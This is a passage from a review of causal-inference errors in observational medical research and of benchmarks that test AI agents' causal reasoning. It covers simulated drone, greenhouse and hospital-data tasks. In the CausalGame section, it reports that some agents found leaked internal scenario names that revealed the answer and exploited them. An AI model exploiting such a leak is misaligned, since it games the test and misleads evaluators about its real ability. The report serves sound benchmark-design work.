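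| Yaacoub and colleagues | 200 drug studies, summer 2022 | The research team, with a form based partly on the target trial | Immortal time 42%; eligibility that depended on events after treatment 32%; patients already on the drug 24%; misclassified treatment 23%; any possible bias 70% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 77 treatment studies, 2018–2020 | Two of three reviewers for each study | High risk of selection or immortal time bias 25%; reporting too unclear to judge 8% |

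The 41% in the first row is the closest of these figures to a rate for collider adjustment. It covers studies that adjusted for a variable measured during follow-up without using a suitable method. That variable could be a mediator, a collider or both, and the published rate does not distinguish between these cases.

None of the rows gives a rate for confounding. Yaacoub and colleagues excluded 262 reports before they started counting, a quarter of them for not accounting for confounding at all. The 70% therefore describes only the remaining reports and omits about 65 with the most basic form of the error.

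Some of the flagged errors may be harmless. One study in the Nguyen sample compared dementia diagnoses in about 425,000 patients taking trazodone or other antidepressants. Patients qualified only on their second prescription, but follow-up began at the first, so the analysis left out anyone who received a dementia diagnosis in between. Dementia develops slowly and the gap between prescriptions may be short, so the exclusion may have had little effect on the results. In another flagged study, the researchers put the excluded patients back into the analysis and got similar results.

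Nguyen and colleagues did not try to measure how far the biases affected conclusions, and Bykov and colleagues call the effect on validity unclear. All of these rates therefore measure the share of papers that are flawed. The share whose conclusions would change can't be higher and is probably a good deal lower. Few of the researchers responsible seem to have noticed the problem. Of the 19 high-risk studies that Nguyen and colleagues found, only five included any attempted remedy, none of them adequate, and six mentioned the bias as a limitation.

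### Causal claims from associational designs

Some medical journals forbid causal language outside randomised trials. Researchers can respond by writing that a diet "is associated with" longer life and then advising people to follow it. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022) looked for this mismatch in 1,170 non-randomised studies from 18 prominent journals. Three reviewers rated each paper. They judged that the wording linking exposure to outcome implied causation strongly in 19% of abstracts, moderately in 33%, weakly in 34% and not at all in 14%. In 44.5% of papers, the recommendations implied causation more strongly than the stated findings did.

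That isn't an error rate, because some of those studies may have had designs good enough to support a causal claim. An earlier review, *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018), compared wording with strength of evidence in the 50 health studies shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015. Two reviewers assessed each study, and a third made the final judgement. They considered the language too strong in 34% of the studies and rated the strength of causal inference as low or very low in 70%. Omitted confounders and poor generalisability were the most severe problems. Widely shared studies are unlikely to be typical, so the 34% shouldn't be read as a rate for medicine as a whole.

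*Watch your language*, a study of veterinary research, cites causal language in 31% of observational studies of obesity and nutrition, and in 60% of social work studies whose designs did not warrant a firm causal conclusion. The teams behind those two figures counted different things, so the gap may be weak evidence of which field is more careful. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) examined 60 studies published in *The BMJ* in 2018. It found that 48% used causal language throughout, 32% avoided it throughout and 20% switched between the two.

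### Checking database studies against randomised trials

Researchers can also test observational methods on questions that randomised trials answer. The RCT-DUPLICATE project imitated 32 drug trials using three US insurance databases. As Wang and Schneeweiss explain in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, the team registered every protocol before analysing outcomes and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics recorded before treatment. They chose trials that looked feasible to imitate, with data on the key confounders, so the results are close to a best case for observational methods.

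One of their tests divides the gap between the two estimates by its standard error:

z = (θ_trial − θ_database) / √(σ²_trial + σ²_database)

Here θ is usually the logarithm of the hazard ratio and σ² is its variance. A pair counts as agreeing if z is between −1.96 and 1.96, and 75% of the pairs did. Imprecise studies pass this test easily. In one kidney disease trial the hazard ratio was 0.61, against 0.80 in the database, but the database interval ran from 0.52 to 1.26, so the two counted as agreeing. Under another test, which requires the database estimate to fall inside the trial's 95% confidence interval, 66% of the pairs agreed.

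The results also provide a rare chance to check the effect of adjustment against a trial. The hazard ratios below come from four of the pairs.

| Trial | Trial result | Database, crude | Database, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| ONTARGET (blood pressure) | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |

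Adjustment removed most of the discrepancy in LEADER and about half of it in ONTARGET. In HORIZON-PFT, it turned a slight apparent harm into a benefit, and in PARADIGM-HF it moved the estimate away from the trial's result. The team had pooled database results for 30 of the 32 trials, and adjustment brought 21 of them closer to the trial's result, moved eight further away and left one unchanged. Even the unadjusted figures compare people newly starting treatment, so they already avoid some of the errors in the previous table.

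Agreement was much higher when the database study could copy the trial closely. In the 16 closest pairs, 88% agreed by the z test and the correlation between trial and database results was 0.93. In the other 16, 69% agreed and the correlation was 0.53. The team devised this split after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the overall figures.

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *DESIGN DIFFERENCES EXPLAIN VARIATION IN RESULTS*, tried to find out which mismatches mattered, using 29 of the pairs. Three stood out:

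- Some trials started treatment in hospital, where insurance claims don't record the drugs given.
- Some made patients stop an existing medicine at randomisation, so the result mixed the effect of starting one drug with the effect of stopping another.
- Some drugs took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stop taking a drug sooner than trial participants do.

Heyard and colleagues used a measure of disagreement on which 1 means no more disagreement than chance would produce. The pairs scored 1.90 before adjustment for these three features and 1.003 after it. That is a remarkably good fit, but the researchers chose the model from 1,024 candidates using only 29 data points, and they call the analysis exploratory.

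If they are right, much of the disagreement arose because the trial and the database study were designed to answer slightly different questions, which isn't confounding and isn't necessarily an error. But the comparison measures only the total gap, and Wang and Schneeweiss say that design differences, chance and leftover confounding are hard to separate. Two biases can also cancel out, so a badly confounded study could match its trial perfectly. RCT-DUPLICATE therefore can't provide a confounding rate, although it suggests that careful researchers with good data usually get close to the right answer.

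A newer and broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gathered 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. By the same z test, 79% of the pairs agreed. Agreement was 87% for the 62 closer emulations, which implies 68% for the other 44. The emulations showed no clear overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate effects, but about four in ten database estimates differed from the trial's by 20% or more. Two emulations of one trial used US veterans' records. Nearly 99% of their patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial, and both disagreed with its result.

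Most of these analysts could have known the answer in advance. Someone who has read the trial may keep adjusting the analysis until it matches, perhaps without meaning to. Only 35% of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues of observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Across 16 comparisons, those studies markedly overestimated the benefit of treatment. RCT-DUPLICATE did better on a small test. For two of its trials, the team finished its analyses before the trial results came out. It estimated hazard ratios of 0.91 and 1.35, and the tr trial results were 0.98 and 1.28, respectively.

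### Smoking and Covid-19

In the spring of 2020, several studies suggested that smokers were less likely to catch Covid-19. In *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, De Lusignan, Dorward and colleagues (2020) analysed 3,802 people tested through a network of general practices and found that smokers had about half the odds of a positive result. Some scientists proposed that nicotine might block the virus, and French doctors planned trials of nicotine patches.

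Tests were scarce, however, and went mainly to people with symptoms. Imagine 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers, with 10% of each group infected, so smoking makes no difference to the risk of infection. Everyone with a cough gets a test. All the infected people cough, but so do 30% of uninfected smokers and 10% of uninfected non-smokers.

| | Infected and tested | Uninfected and tested | Share testing positive |
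|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 1,000 | 2,700 | 27% |
| Non-smokers | 1,000 | 900 | 53% |

Among people tested for COVID-19, smoking appears to halve the risk of infection. Getting tested is a collider here, because infection and smoker's cough both lead to it. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) made the general argument in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*. They showed that people in UK Biobank, a large volunteer cohort, who had been tested differed from the other participants in many ways, including genetic and behavioural traits.

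A second error, adjusting for a consequence of the exposure, could produce a similar result in data without this selection. Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY*, followed the health records of 17 million adults in England, whether or not they had been tested. After adjustment for age and sex, current smokers had a hazard ratio of 1.14 for Covid-19 death. With every covariate in the model, the ratio fell to 0.89, which would suggest that smoking was protective. But the covariates included chronic lung disease, which smoking causes. When the researchers adjusted only for demographic factors, the ratio was 1.07, with a confidence interval that included 1. They warned readers not to interpret the fully adjusted figure causally.

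Later work suggested that smoking worsens Covid-19 outcomes. In *Smoking and COVID-19 outcomes*, Clift, von Ende and colleagues (2021) used UK Biobank data and found that current smokers had about 80% higher odds of going to hospital with Covid-19. People with a genetic tendency to take up smoking also had higher risks, which is harder to explain by smokers' other habits. Selection could bias these results too, because UK Biobank participants are volunteers.

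The dispute over infection lasted longer. Simons, Shahab and colleagues (2020), who kept a running review of the evidence, pooled the better studies and still found about a quarter less infection among current smokers than among people who had never smoked. Selective testing or smokers not admitting that they smoke could explain the difference, but that doesn't prove that either did. The claim that smoking protects against severe Covid-19 had much weaker support.

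### Why the human rates vary so much

Part of the spread reflects real differences between studies. Bykov and colleagues found a median of one major flaw in cohort studies that compared new users of one drug with new users of another, and a median of three in those that compared existing users with non-users. Even specialists often don't use the safer design. *New‐user and prevalent‐user designs and the definition of study time origin* covers 89 cohort studies in pharmacoepidemiology journals, and 40% of them reported using new users in both groups. Only about half of that 40%, or roughly a fifth of all 89 studies, also reported lining up the timing of eligibility, treatment and follow-up.

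How often emulations match their trials also depends on the field. *Target trial emulation in oncology* reports that in only nine of 21 emulations did the estimate both fall within the trial's confidence interval and agree with the trial on statistical significance. Those nine reproduced a median of 80% of the trial's entry criteria, compared with 52% for the others.

The measured rate of disagreement between studies can more than double depending on how disagreement is defined. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* compares the two kinds of evidence across 346 meta-analyses. Their results differed by more than chance would explain in 15.6% of the meta-analyses, but led to different statistical conclusions about the drug in 37.6%. Statistical conclusions can differ even when two studies estimate the same effect, because a small study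 may miss significance where a large one reaches it.

Estimates also depend on how assessors judge bias. Nguyen and colleagues counted studies at "high risk", while Yaacoub and colleagues counted any "possible" bias, which explains part of the gap between 25% and 70%. Hansford and colleagues cite the same Yaacoub study for a figure of over 75%, so even reports of a single study's main result can differ. Trained readers also disagree about what ordinary words imply. In the 2022 study by Haber and colleagues, more than half the reviewers thought "association" had at least some causal implication, and the rest thought it had none.

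Auditors of machine-learning papers have less evidence about human error rates. The count by Bianchi and colleagues excluded experimental design, and a rate from insurance-claims studies is a poor guide to how often people selectively discard training runs. Auditors would probably have to measure the human baseline themselves.

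## Tests in simulated worlds where the right answer is known

When RCT-DUPLICATE's database studies disagreed with the trials, nobody could tell how much of the gap came from confounding, because the true effect in the database patients was unknown. Researchers who test AI agents can avoid this problem by generating the data from a structural causal model, a set of equations they write themselves. They then know the effect of every intervention, including ones the agent never tries. For example, if the equations give a drug no effect on recovery, they know that an agent is wrong to conclude that the drug works.

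To build such a test, the designers choose a causal diagram that contains a source of error, such as a common cause of treatment and recovery. They write matching equations, generate data from them and write a story around the variables. They hide the equations from the agent, and sometimes the common cause too. In the more demanding tests, the agent can also run experiments. When it sets a variable, the simulator applies Pearl's definition of an intervention and returns new data. The designers can then compare the agent's conclusion with the equations, simulate its recommendation to see if it works, and check its explanation against the diagram.

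These tests measure trap failure rates, so they can't show how many papers contain errors.

### Recognising a bias with fewer and fewer hints

Du and colleagues built their drink-label test alongside a larger benchmark called CausalPitfalls. The benchmark has 15 kinds of challenge and 75 datasets, five for each challenge, and every dataset has more than 500 rows. The challenges include Simpson's paradox, where age confounds the effect of a drug on recovery, and Berkson's selection bias, where the example involves two diseases and hospital admission.

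Every challenge has five versions of its question. For Simpson's paradox, the easiest version names the confounder, tells the model to adjust for it and asks whether the paradox is present. The middle version mentions only "relevant confounders". The hardest gives no hints and asks whether the treatment affects the outcome.

Ten models answered the questions in two ways. Without code, they read the raw data in the prompt. With code, they saw the column names and ten sample rows, wrote a Python analysis and interpreted its output. The table gives the share of available marks they earned.

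| Challenge | Ten-model average, without code | Ten-model average, with code | Best model, without code | Best model, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson's paradox | 31% | 41% | 47% | 76% |
| Selection bias | 11% | 17% | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI's o4-mini was the best model in every case. Using code raised its score by 29 points on Simpson's paradox but only 12 on selection bias. That may be because calculating recovery rates by age group exposes the reversal, whereas no calculation on data from hospital patients alone can show that admission created the association.

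A low mark doesn't always mean a wrong conclusion. For full marks on selection bias, a model had to identify the collider, state that the diseases are independent, propose a valid correction such as weighting, and conclude that there is no true association. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the answers. Three statistics PhD students marked 150 of the same answers, and their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

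o4-mini scored much lower on harder questions, which gave fewer hints. Across all 15 challenges, its score fell from 61% on the easiest questions to 18% on the hardest without code, and from 57% to 33% with code. Some of the drop may come from the marking, if only the easier questions ask for steps that earn marks. But few research questions name the confounder in advance, so the hardest questions are closer to real working conditions.

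These results are dated, because the newest of the ten models came out in April 2025. The drink-label test is just as dated. Its data included both confounders, lifestyle and health awareness, so the models could have adjusted for them. Each model was right in two of the four combinations of name and true effect, a result it could have reached without using the data.

Du and colleagues also gave the models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the figures showed a bias in favour of men. Every model got this wrong. Some attributed the raw difference in success rates to gender. Others wrongly diagnosed Simpson's paradox, even though women were not applying disproportionately to the more competitive fields. The differences within fields were consistent with chance.

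### Learning from the drones that came back

CausalPitfalls supplies finished datasets, whereas agents in CausalGame (July 2026) have to collect some of their own data. Chen and colleagues gave each agent 200 drones to use in up to ten test deployments, and usually gave it records of past flights too. The agent then submitted one final design, and the simulator flew 1,000 drones built to that design.

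In the antenna scenario, where a working antenna gives the drone away, the antenna starts with 50 health points. If a storm does *d* points of damage and the agent has given the antenna *x* units of armour, the remaining health is:

h = max(0, 50 − d + min(3.5x, 0.8d))

The enemy's probability of detecting a drone is p + 0.75 × h/50 if the drone's antenna works and 0.3p if the antenna is dead, where *p* is the baseline chance of detection.

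Suppose the baseline chance of detection is 20% and a storm does 60 points of damage. Without armour, the storm destroys the antenna and the chance falls to 6%. With 10 units of armour, the antenna keeps 25 points and the chance rises to 57.5%.

The agent can inspect only the drones that returned, so their broken antennas can look like a weakness. But it learns how many drones survived each deployment, so it can test antenna armour by comparing the survival of a batch that has it with one that doesn't. The best design has no antenna armour, and about 82% of drones with that design survive.

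In a second group of scenarios, the trap is a hidden common cause. Drones that fly low are lost more often because electromagnetic interference happens to be stronger in the low zones. The agent can't see the interference at first, so it might upgrade the engine to let the drones fly higher. The designers took the idea from William Farr's work on cholera. People on higher ground caught less cholera because the contaminated water was lower down, but altitude itself seemed to protect them. With the best design, which combines a shield with a signal filter, about 80% of the drones survive.

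Thirty models each played 14 scenarios three times. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, compared with 78–85% for the best possible designs and 52% for random ones. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its default setting, 67.8% at "high" and 65.4% at "extra high".

The 68.0% understates how well the agents handled confounding and selection, because two of the 14 scenarios mainly test something other than the three errors. In those two, conditions change between the test deployments and the final mission, so a design that did well in testing can fail. The 30 models averaged only 33% and 25% in them. Without these scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 74%, with 79% in the six antenna scenarios, which is not far from the optimum, and 70% in the six interference scenarios.

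Chen and colleagues measured the effect of selection by running the basic version of each trap with a balanced sample of records. Average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. It rose from 67% to 74% in the antenna scenario and from 60% to 71% in the interference scenario, closing about half the gap to the best possible design in each. The gain was similar when models wrote code in a single turn, from 65.4% to 72.6%.

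Few agents explained why their designs worked. Three AI judges marked the written reports, and only 5–7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. The judges agreed only moderately on these marks, but the agents' choices also suggest weak causal reasoning. In about 10% of 504 antenna sessions, the agent tried antenna armour in the right range (5 or less) and then submitted a design with 10 or more. One Claude Opus 4.5 agent saw 70% of its drones survive with armour of 5 and still went back to 10.

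Agents that explained the cause got more dependable results. Among designs with 75–85% survival in testing, those with a correct causal explanation did an average of 3 points better in the final mission than in testing, while the rest did 4.5 points worse. Some of the unexplained successes were probably due to luck in small batches.

In early runs, the simulator exposed each scenario's internal name, which could give away the trap, and some agents found it. Across the 13 affected models, agents repeated the hidden name in 20% to 62% of trials, and having it raised survival by an average of 18.5 points in those trials. Chen and colleagues removed the leak before collecting their main results. Anyone running such a test has to keep the answer out of the agent's reach, and the agent's trace is a good place to check for leaks.

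### Misled by the bias, or unable to find the dose?

An agent that submits a bad drone may have fallen for the trap, or it may have understood the problem and run out of tests. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, tried to tell these failures apart by grading every experiment an agent ran. (They are a different group from the CausalGame team.)

The agent must find out why a system's output has dropped and recommend a fix. The system might be a greenhouse, a battery factory or a hospital ward, with about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls and see the results on a fresh batch of 400. It can run at most 15 experiments, so it can't test every control separately.

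In one simulated greenhouse, the irrigation system runs about 12 times a day when it should run nearly 26 times. This causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with yield, but only because all three depend on the planting date, which the agent can't see. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause. Correcting the irrigation raises the typical yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

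Chen and colleagues score a fix by the share of the possible improvement it achieves:

B = (result with the agent's fix − result with no change) / (result with the best fix − result with no change)

A fix passes if B is at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, that means a yield of about 1,005. An agent that finds the right control but uses half the necessary dose will usually fail.

Each world has one of nine causal structures. The table shows how often three leading models, one from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, found a fix that passed.

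| Structure | What makes it difficult | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | Something that shares a cause with the outcome looks like the cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Confounded reversal | In the passive data, the control seems to work in the opposite direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Collider or selection | The passive records have been through a selection filter | 58% | 56% | 50% |
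| Instrument only | Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Dose window | Both too little and too much fail | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Competing causes | Two separate causes both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
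| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause to fix | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The first three rows are the most relevant to an audit, and the models failed in roughly 40% to 60% of those worlds. Small differences between the models mean little because the GPT models attempted only six worlds of each type, three times each, while Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 60. For GPT-6 Astra, the gap between 61% and 56% is one attempt out of 18.

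The failures in those rows may not all be causal errors. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better on the dose window, where the main difficulty is finding the right amount, than on the confounded reversal. The record of experiments helps distinguish causal errors from other failures, since it covers all nine structures and shows the share of runs that reached each stage.

| | Tested a true lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
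|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| All 12 models | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

A "true lever" is a control that acts on the real cause. An agent fooled by misleading correlations will tend to test the wrong controls or push the right one the wrong way, so its runs will tend to fail in the first two columns. Claude Opus 5.5 lost more than half its runs in those columns. GPT-6 Astra lost only 11%, but half its runs never included a working fix. The GPT models' failed answers most often lacked a second control or the right dose. A paper based on such a run could correctly report that a control helps but recommend too little of it.

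Chen and colleagues caution that their record shows where an investigation stopped but not why. With about 25 controls and 15 experiments, an agent can miss the true lever even if no bias misled it. They also counted a lever as tested only if the agent changed it without changing any other control, so an agent that tends to change several at once will look worse in the first column.

Once an agent had run a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time. Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct account of the cause, the misleading signals and the direction of each lever's effect. This may not matter to a factory manager, but it matters in a research paper, where the explanation is often the main claim.

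A simple script did about as well as the best agent. It ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions and then searches for the best dose. It fixed 51% of the 54 worlds that every model attempted, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. On the full set of 540 worlds, the script fixed 53% and Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 36.5%. The correlations are confounded, but the script uses them only to decide what to test.

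The script also had an advantage over the agents because it kept all its data in memory. At each turn, the agents saw only their latest result and their own notes, though they could run code on the stored data. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the full history, the share of worlds in which it found and explained a working fix rose from 41% to 56%. Some of the failures therefore come from a memory limit that an agent doing real research might not have.

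The models did much better when someone else framed the question. In a companion test, agents could sample data or run experiments to answer yes/no questions about named variables, such as whether one affects another. Nine of 17 models scored 96% or higher with at least one of the agent designs Chen and colleagues tried. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 96% and 100%, yet it recommended a working fix in only 2% of the failing systems. GPT-6 Astra, which did best at repairs, scored between 62% and 94% on the yes/no questions, depending on the agent design.

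The companion worlds are also easier because they have no hidden variables. Even so, a high score on stated causal questions is weak evidence that an agent will choose the right comparison when it has to plan the study itself.

### Declining to answer when the data can't settle it

An agent in ACED can avoid confounding by running an experiment. An agent working from a downloaded dataset often can't, and sometimes it should conclude that the data don't answer the question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested whether agents would do this. It gave 12 agents two exams based on 953 generated scenes, each with a story, a dataset and a hidden causal model. One exam has 100 tasks in a realistic mix, and the other has 200 harder tasks.

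In some tasks, the effect is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data on the recorded variables could not determine it without further assumptions. The agent can enter an explicit "no answer", which is the only response that scores on these tasks.

One scene concerns farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigating their land. Irrigation increases soil erosion, but soil permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much soil is lost. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation. Economists call such a variable an instrument, and they can use it to learn about an effect despite hidden confounding. But to estimate the average effect across all the farms, they need an extra assumption that the causal diagram doesn't include, for example that irrigation does the same damage on every farm.

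Every model worked out the causal diagram from the story almost perfectly. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an unidentifiable effect was identifiable, usually because the scene contained an instrument. The exam is stricter than a good referee would be, since some of these answers might be acceptable in a paper that stated and defended the extra assumption they require.

Leban and colleagues report that even models that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. A model that failed to decline such a question while writing a paper would probably make a causal claim that no adjustment set could support.

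GPT-6 Astra made the best decisions overall, passing 96% of the right-or-wrong tasks on the realistic exam and 90% on the hard one. The weakest model, Gemma 4 26B, passed 59% and 47%. The agent should answer in some of these tasks and decline in others.

A single run can make a model look more reliable than it is. Leban and colleagues ran three models ten times each on a set of 45 tasks. GPT-6 Astra gave consistent results on the tasks graded right or wrong, but GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B often passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another. An auditor who sees either of those two models decline an unanswerable question once can't assume that it will do so again.

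### How far the results carry over

All four benchmarks use invented worlds, which are tidier than real research. Chen and colleagues, who designed CausalGame, accept that its scenarios are much simpler than real discovery. ACED leaves out measurement error and change over time, so it can't test for mistakes such as immortal time bias. Its designers, Chen and colleagues, warn against treating a good score as evidence that a system is ready for real scientific work.

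Leban and colleagues do the most to answer this objection. They used real datasets to set the realistic exam's mix of variable types, causal structures and answerable questions, and took some of their equations from biochemistry. The results were also stable when they changed the stories and variable names in matched scenes. This makes it less likely that the results depend on the particular stories, but changing the stories and names doesn't reproduce the miscoded values and missing documentation that an agent would find in a real file. An advantage of invented data is that no model can have read the answer during training.

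A more serious objection to ACED is that its names and units are realistic but its causal roles are random. An experienced grower would suspect the irrigation early on, but in another ACED greenhouse the irrigation might do nothing. The designers made the roles random so that agents would have to find the cause by experiment. To check whether names gave away answers in the companion test, they had Claude Opus 5.5 guess without seeing any data. It got 45% right with the real names and 44% with anonymous ones.

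That check shows that the names don't leak the answers, but the task still differs from research in an established field, where background knowledge usually helps. ACED probably understates how well agents would do on familiar subjects. It may be a better guide to how they would do on new ones, where a plausible guess from the variable names could be wrong, as it was in the drink-label test. The designers suggest adding worlds where subject knowledge narrows the search without giving the answer.

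Every ACED world contains a trap, while CausalGame includes versions without the selection and CausalDS mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. Those two can therefore show how agents behave when a particular problem is absent, but not how often the problem arises in published research.

The agents also had more warning than they would in ordinary work. CausalGame told them that some environmental data were hidden and that they should look for them. ACED required every answer to list the misleading signals, so agents knew there were some to find. Someone who asks an agent whether a treatment works may give no such warning, and o4-mini's scores on CausalPitfalls fell sharply without hints. Traps may well be rarer in real research than in these tests, but agents could fall for a larger share of them.

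## Tests on questions taken from published studies

Researchers can give an agent the data behind a published study instead of simulated data, ask it the study's question and compare its choices with the authors'. Nobody knows the true effect in such data, so researchers have to use the published analysis as the reference instead.

### Naming a design and specifying it

An agent can fail at identification, for example by choosing the wrong adjustment set, or at estimation, by making a calculation error. A test that scores only the final number doesn't distinguish these failures, and it gives full credit to a wrong design whose estimate happens to be near the published figure. A benchmark released in 2026 therefore scores identification and estimation separately. It has 174 questions about 139 real datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks.

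For each question, the agent gets the dataset and a description of its variables. It has to name the research strategy, treatment, outcome, control variables and the exact effect to estimate, then estimate it. The designers tested GPT-5.3, which could write and run Python code. It named the right strategy for 81% of the questions but got the whole specification right for only 38%.

| Strategy | What the analyst compares | Questions | Right strategy | Whole design right | Median error in the estimate |
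|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Treated and untreated units with similar recorded characteristics | 40 | 40% | 30% | 4% |
| Difference-in-differences | The change over time in a treated group and in an untreated one | 67 | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| Regression discontinuity | Units just above and just below a cutoff, such as narrow winners and losers of elections | 44 | 95% | 11% | 21% |
| Instrumental variable | Units that an outside influence pushed towards the treatment and units that it didn't | 22 | 86% | 36% | 50% |

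(The remaining question concerned a randomised trial, and GPT-5.3 got it right.)

Some of the 62% of answers marked wrong may contain no causal error. In 28 of the regression discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 chose the right strategy but gave the effect at the cutoff the wrong technical name, which does not bias the estimate. If those 28 answers had no other fault, counting them as correct would raise the score from 38% to 54%.

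The marks for control variables are more informative about confounding and collider adjustment. GPT-5.3 left out a necessary control in 42 answers (24%) and included a harmful one, such as a variable measured after the treatment, in 10 (6%). One question was about how gender quotas in parliament affect public health spending. The reference analysis adjusts for five earlier characteristics of each country, including its foreign aid, oil and trade, but GPT-5.3 used no controls.

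Most of the failures in the table's top row come from a single textbook dataset about home visits to infants. On 24 questions, GPT-5.3 treated these data as coming from a randomised trial, although the description didn't mention random assignment. The designers suspect that the word "assignment" in the question misled it. The model may also have memorised that the original programme was a randomised trial. The statistician Jennifer Hill later removed part of the treated group to create a confounded dataset for testing methods. Under either explanation, the 24 failures are closer to one repeated mistake than to independent errors.

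The median error in that row was only 4%, so some of the wrong designs must have produced nearly the right number. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.3 got the direction of the effect wrong in only two answers, far fewer than the number with flawed designs. About a fifth of its answers differed from the reference on statistical significance.

Some of the questions reveal part of the study's design. One is about people whose turnout in an election changed because of "the study's experimental encouragement", which is a strong hint to use the encouragement as an instrument. An agent given a vaguer question would probably name the right strategy less often.

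### Matching the published controls

Models also did poorly on control variables in *CauSciBench* (2026), a set of more than 300 questions that Acharya, Zhang and colleagues collected from publications, textbooks and simulated scenarios. On the questions from publications, OpenAI's o3 matched the published treatment 83% of the time and the published outcome 95%, but the published controls only 52%. The figures for GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, were 79%, 95% and 55%.

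Choosing a method was the other main difficulty. The models often defaulted to ordinary regression, which recovers a causal effect only if the controls account for all the confounding. One question, from a 1993 paper by the economist David Card, is how education affects earnings. People who stay in school longer may also have more ability or richer parents, and the benchmark's dataset includes neither variable. Card used the presence of a nearby four-year college as an instrument. His estimate was 0.132 on a logarithmic scale, or about 14% higher wages for each extra year of education. An agent that regresses wages on education and the recorded controls would not remove the confounding by ability.

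A low score for controls is harder to interpret, because several adjustment sets can be valid for the same question. Suppose doctors decide whom to treat by looking only at a triage score, which depends on how severe the illness is. Severity also affects recovery. The back-door path is then:

treatment ← triage score ← severity → recovery

Adjusting for either the score or severity blocks this path. If the published study adjusted for severity and the agent adjusts for the score, they have no controls in common, yet both are right. An agent could also match nine of ten published controls and still be wrong, because the one it missed was the only one that mattered.

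An agent can score lower for avoiding an error. The Card dataset includes work experience and marital status, both of which a person's education may influence. If a published analysis adjusts for such variables, an agent that leaves them out to estimate the total effect will look less accurate than one that copies the analysis.

The 174-question benchmark reduces this problem by listing the controls an answer must include and those it must leave out, and by accepting harmless extras. GPT-5.3 satisfied both lists on 71% of the questions. That figure isn't comparable with o3's 52%, because the questions and marking differ and o3 is an older model. The more lenient marking doesn't completely solve the problem, because an agent that adjusted for the triage score would still fail if the list of necessary controls named severity.

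Marking the estimates raises a similar problem. Acharya and colleagues count an estimate as correct if it is within 5% of the published value, which for Card's study means between 0.125 and 0.139. But the published standard error is 0.049, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.23. A competent reanalysis could easily produce an estimate outside the 5% range but well inside the confidence interval.

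### Finding the right patients in a hospital database

These questions come with a prepared data file, so the agent doesn't have to decide whom to study. *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tests that decision with RWE-bench, a set of 162 tasks based on published studies. All the studies used MIMIC-IV, a database covering about 300,000 patients at a Boston hospital.

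In RWE-bench, the agent receives the methods section of a published study as a protocol, with any results removed. It must find the eligible patients in the raw tables, construct the variables, run the analysis and answer questions about its findings. Because the protocol already specifies the design and the adjustment set, the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can carry out someone else's plan.

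A task counts as a success only if the agent answers every multiple-choice question correctly and agrees with the paper on the statistical significance of every result and the direction of every effect. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 39.9% of the tasks. It finished nearly all of them, so most of its failures came from wrong or different results. It matched 60% of the individual effect estimates, but its success rate was 23% on the 32 tasks with the most results to match.

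The software around the model strongly affected the results. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 31% of the tasks in one agent framework but only 1% in another, where it often submitted its first answer, asked whether to continue and stopped. This difference had nothing to do with causal reasoning. Newer models have overtaken both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

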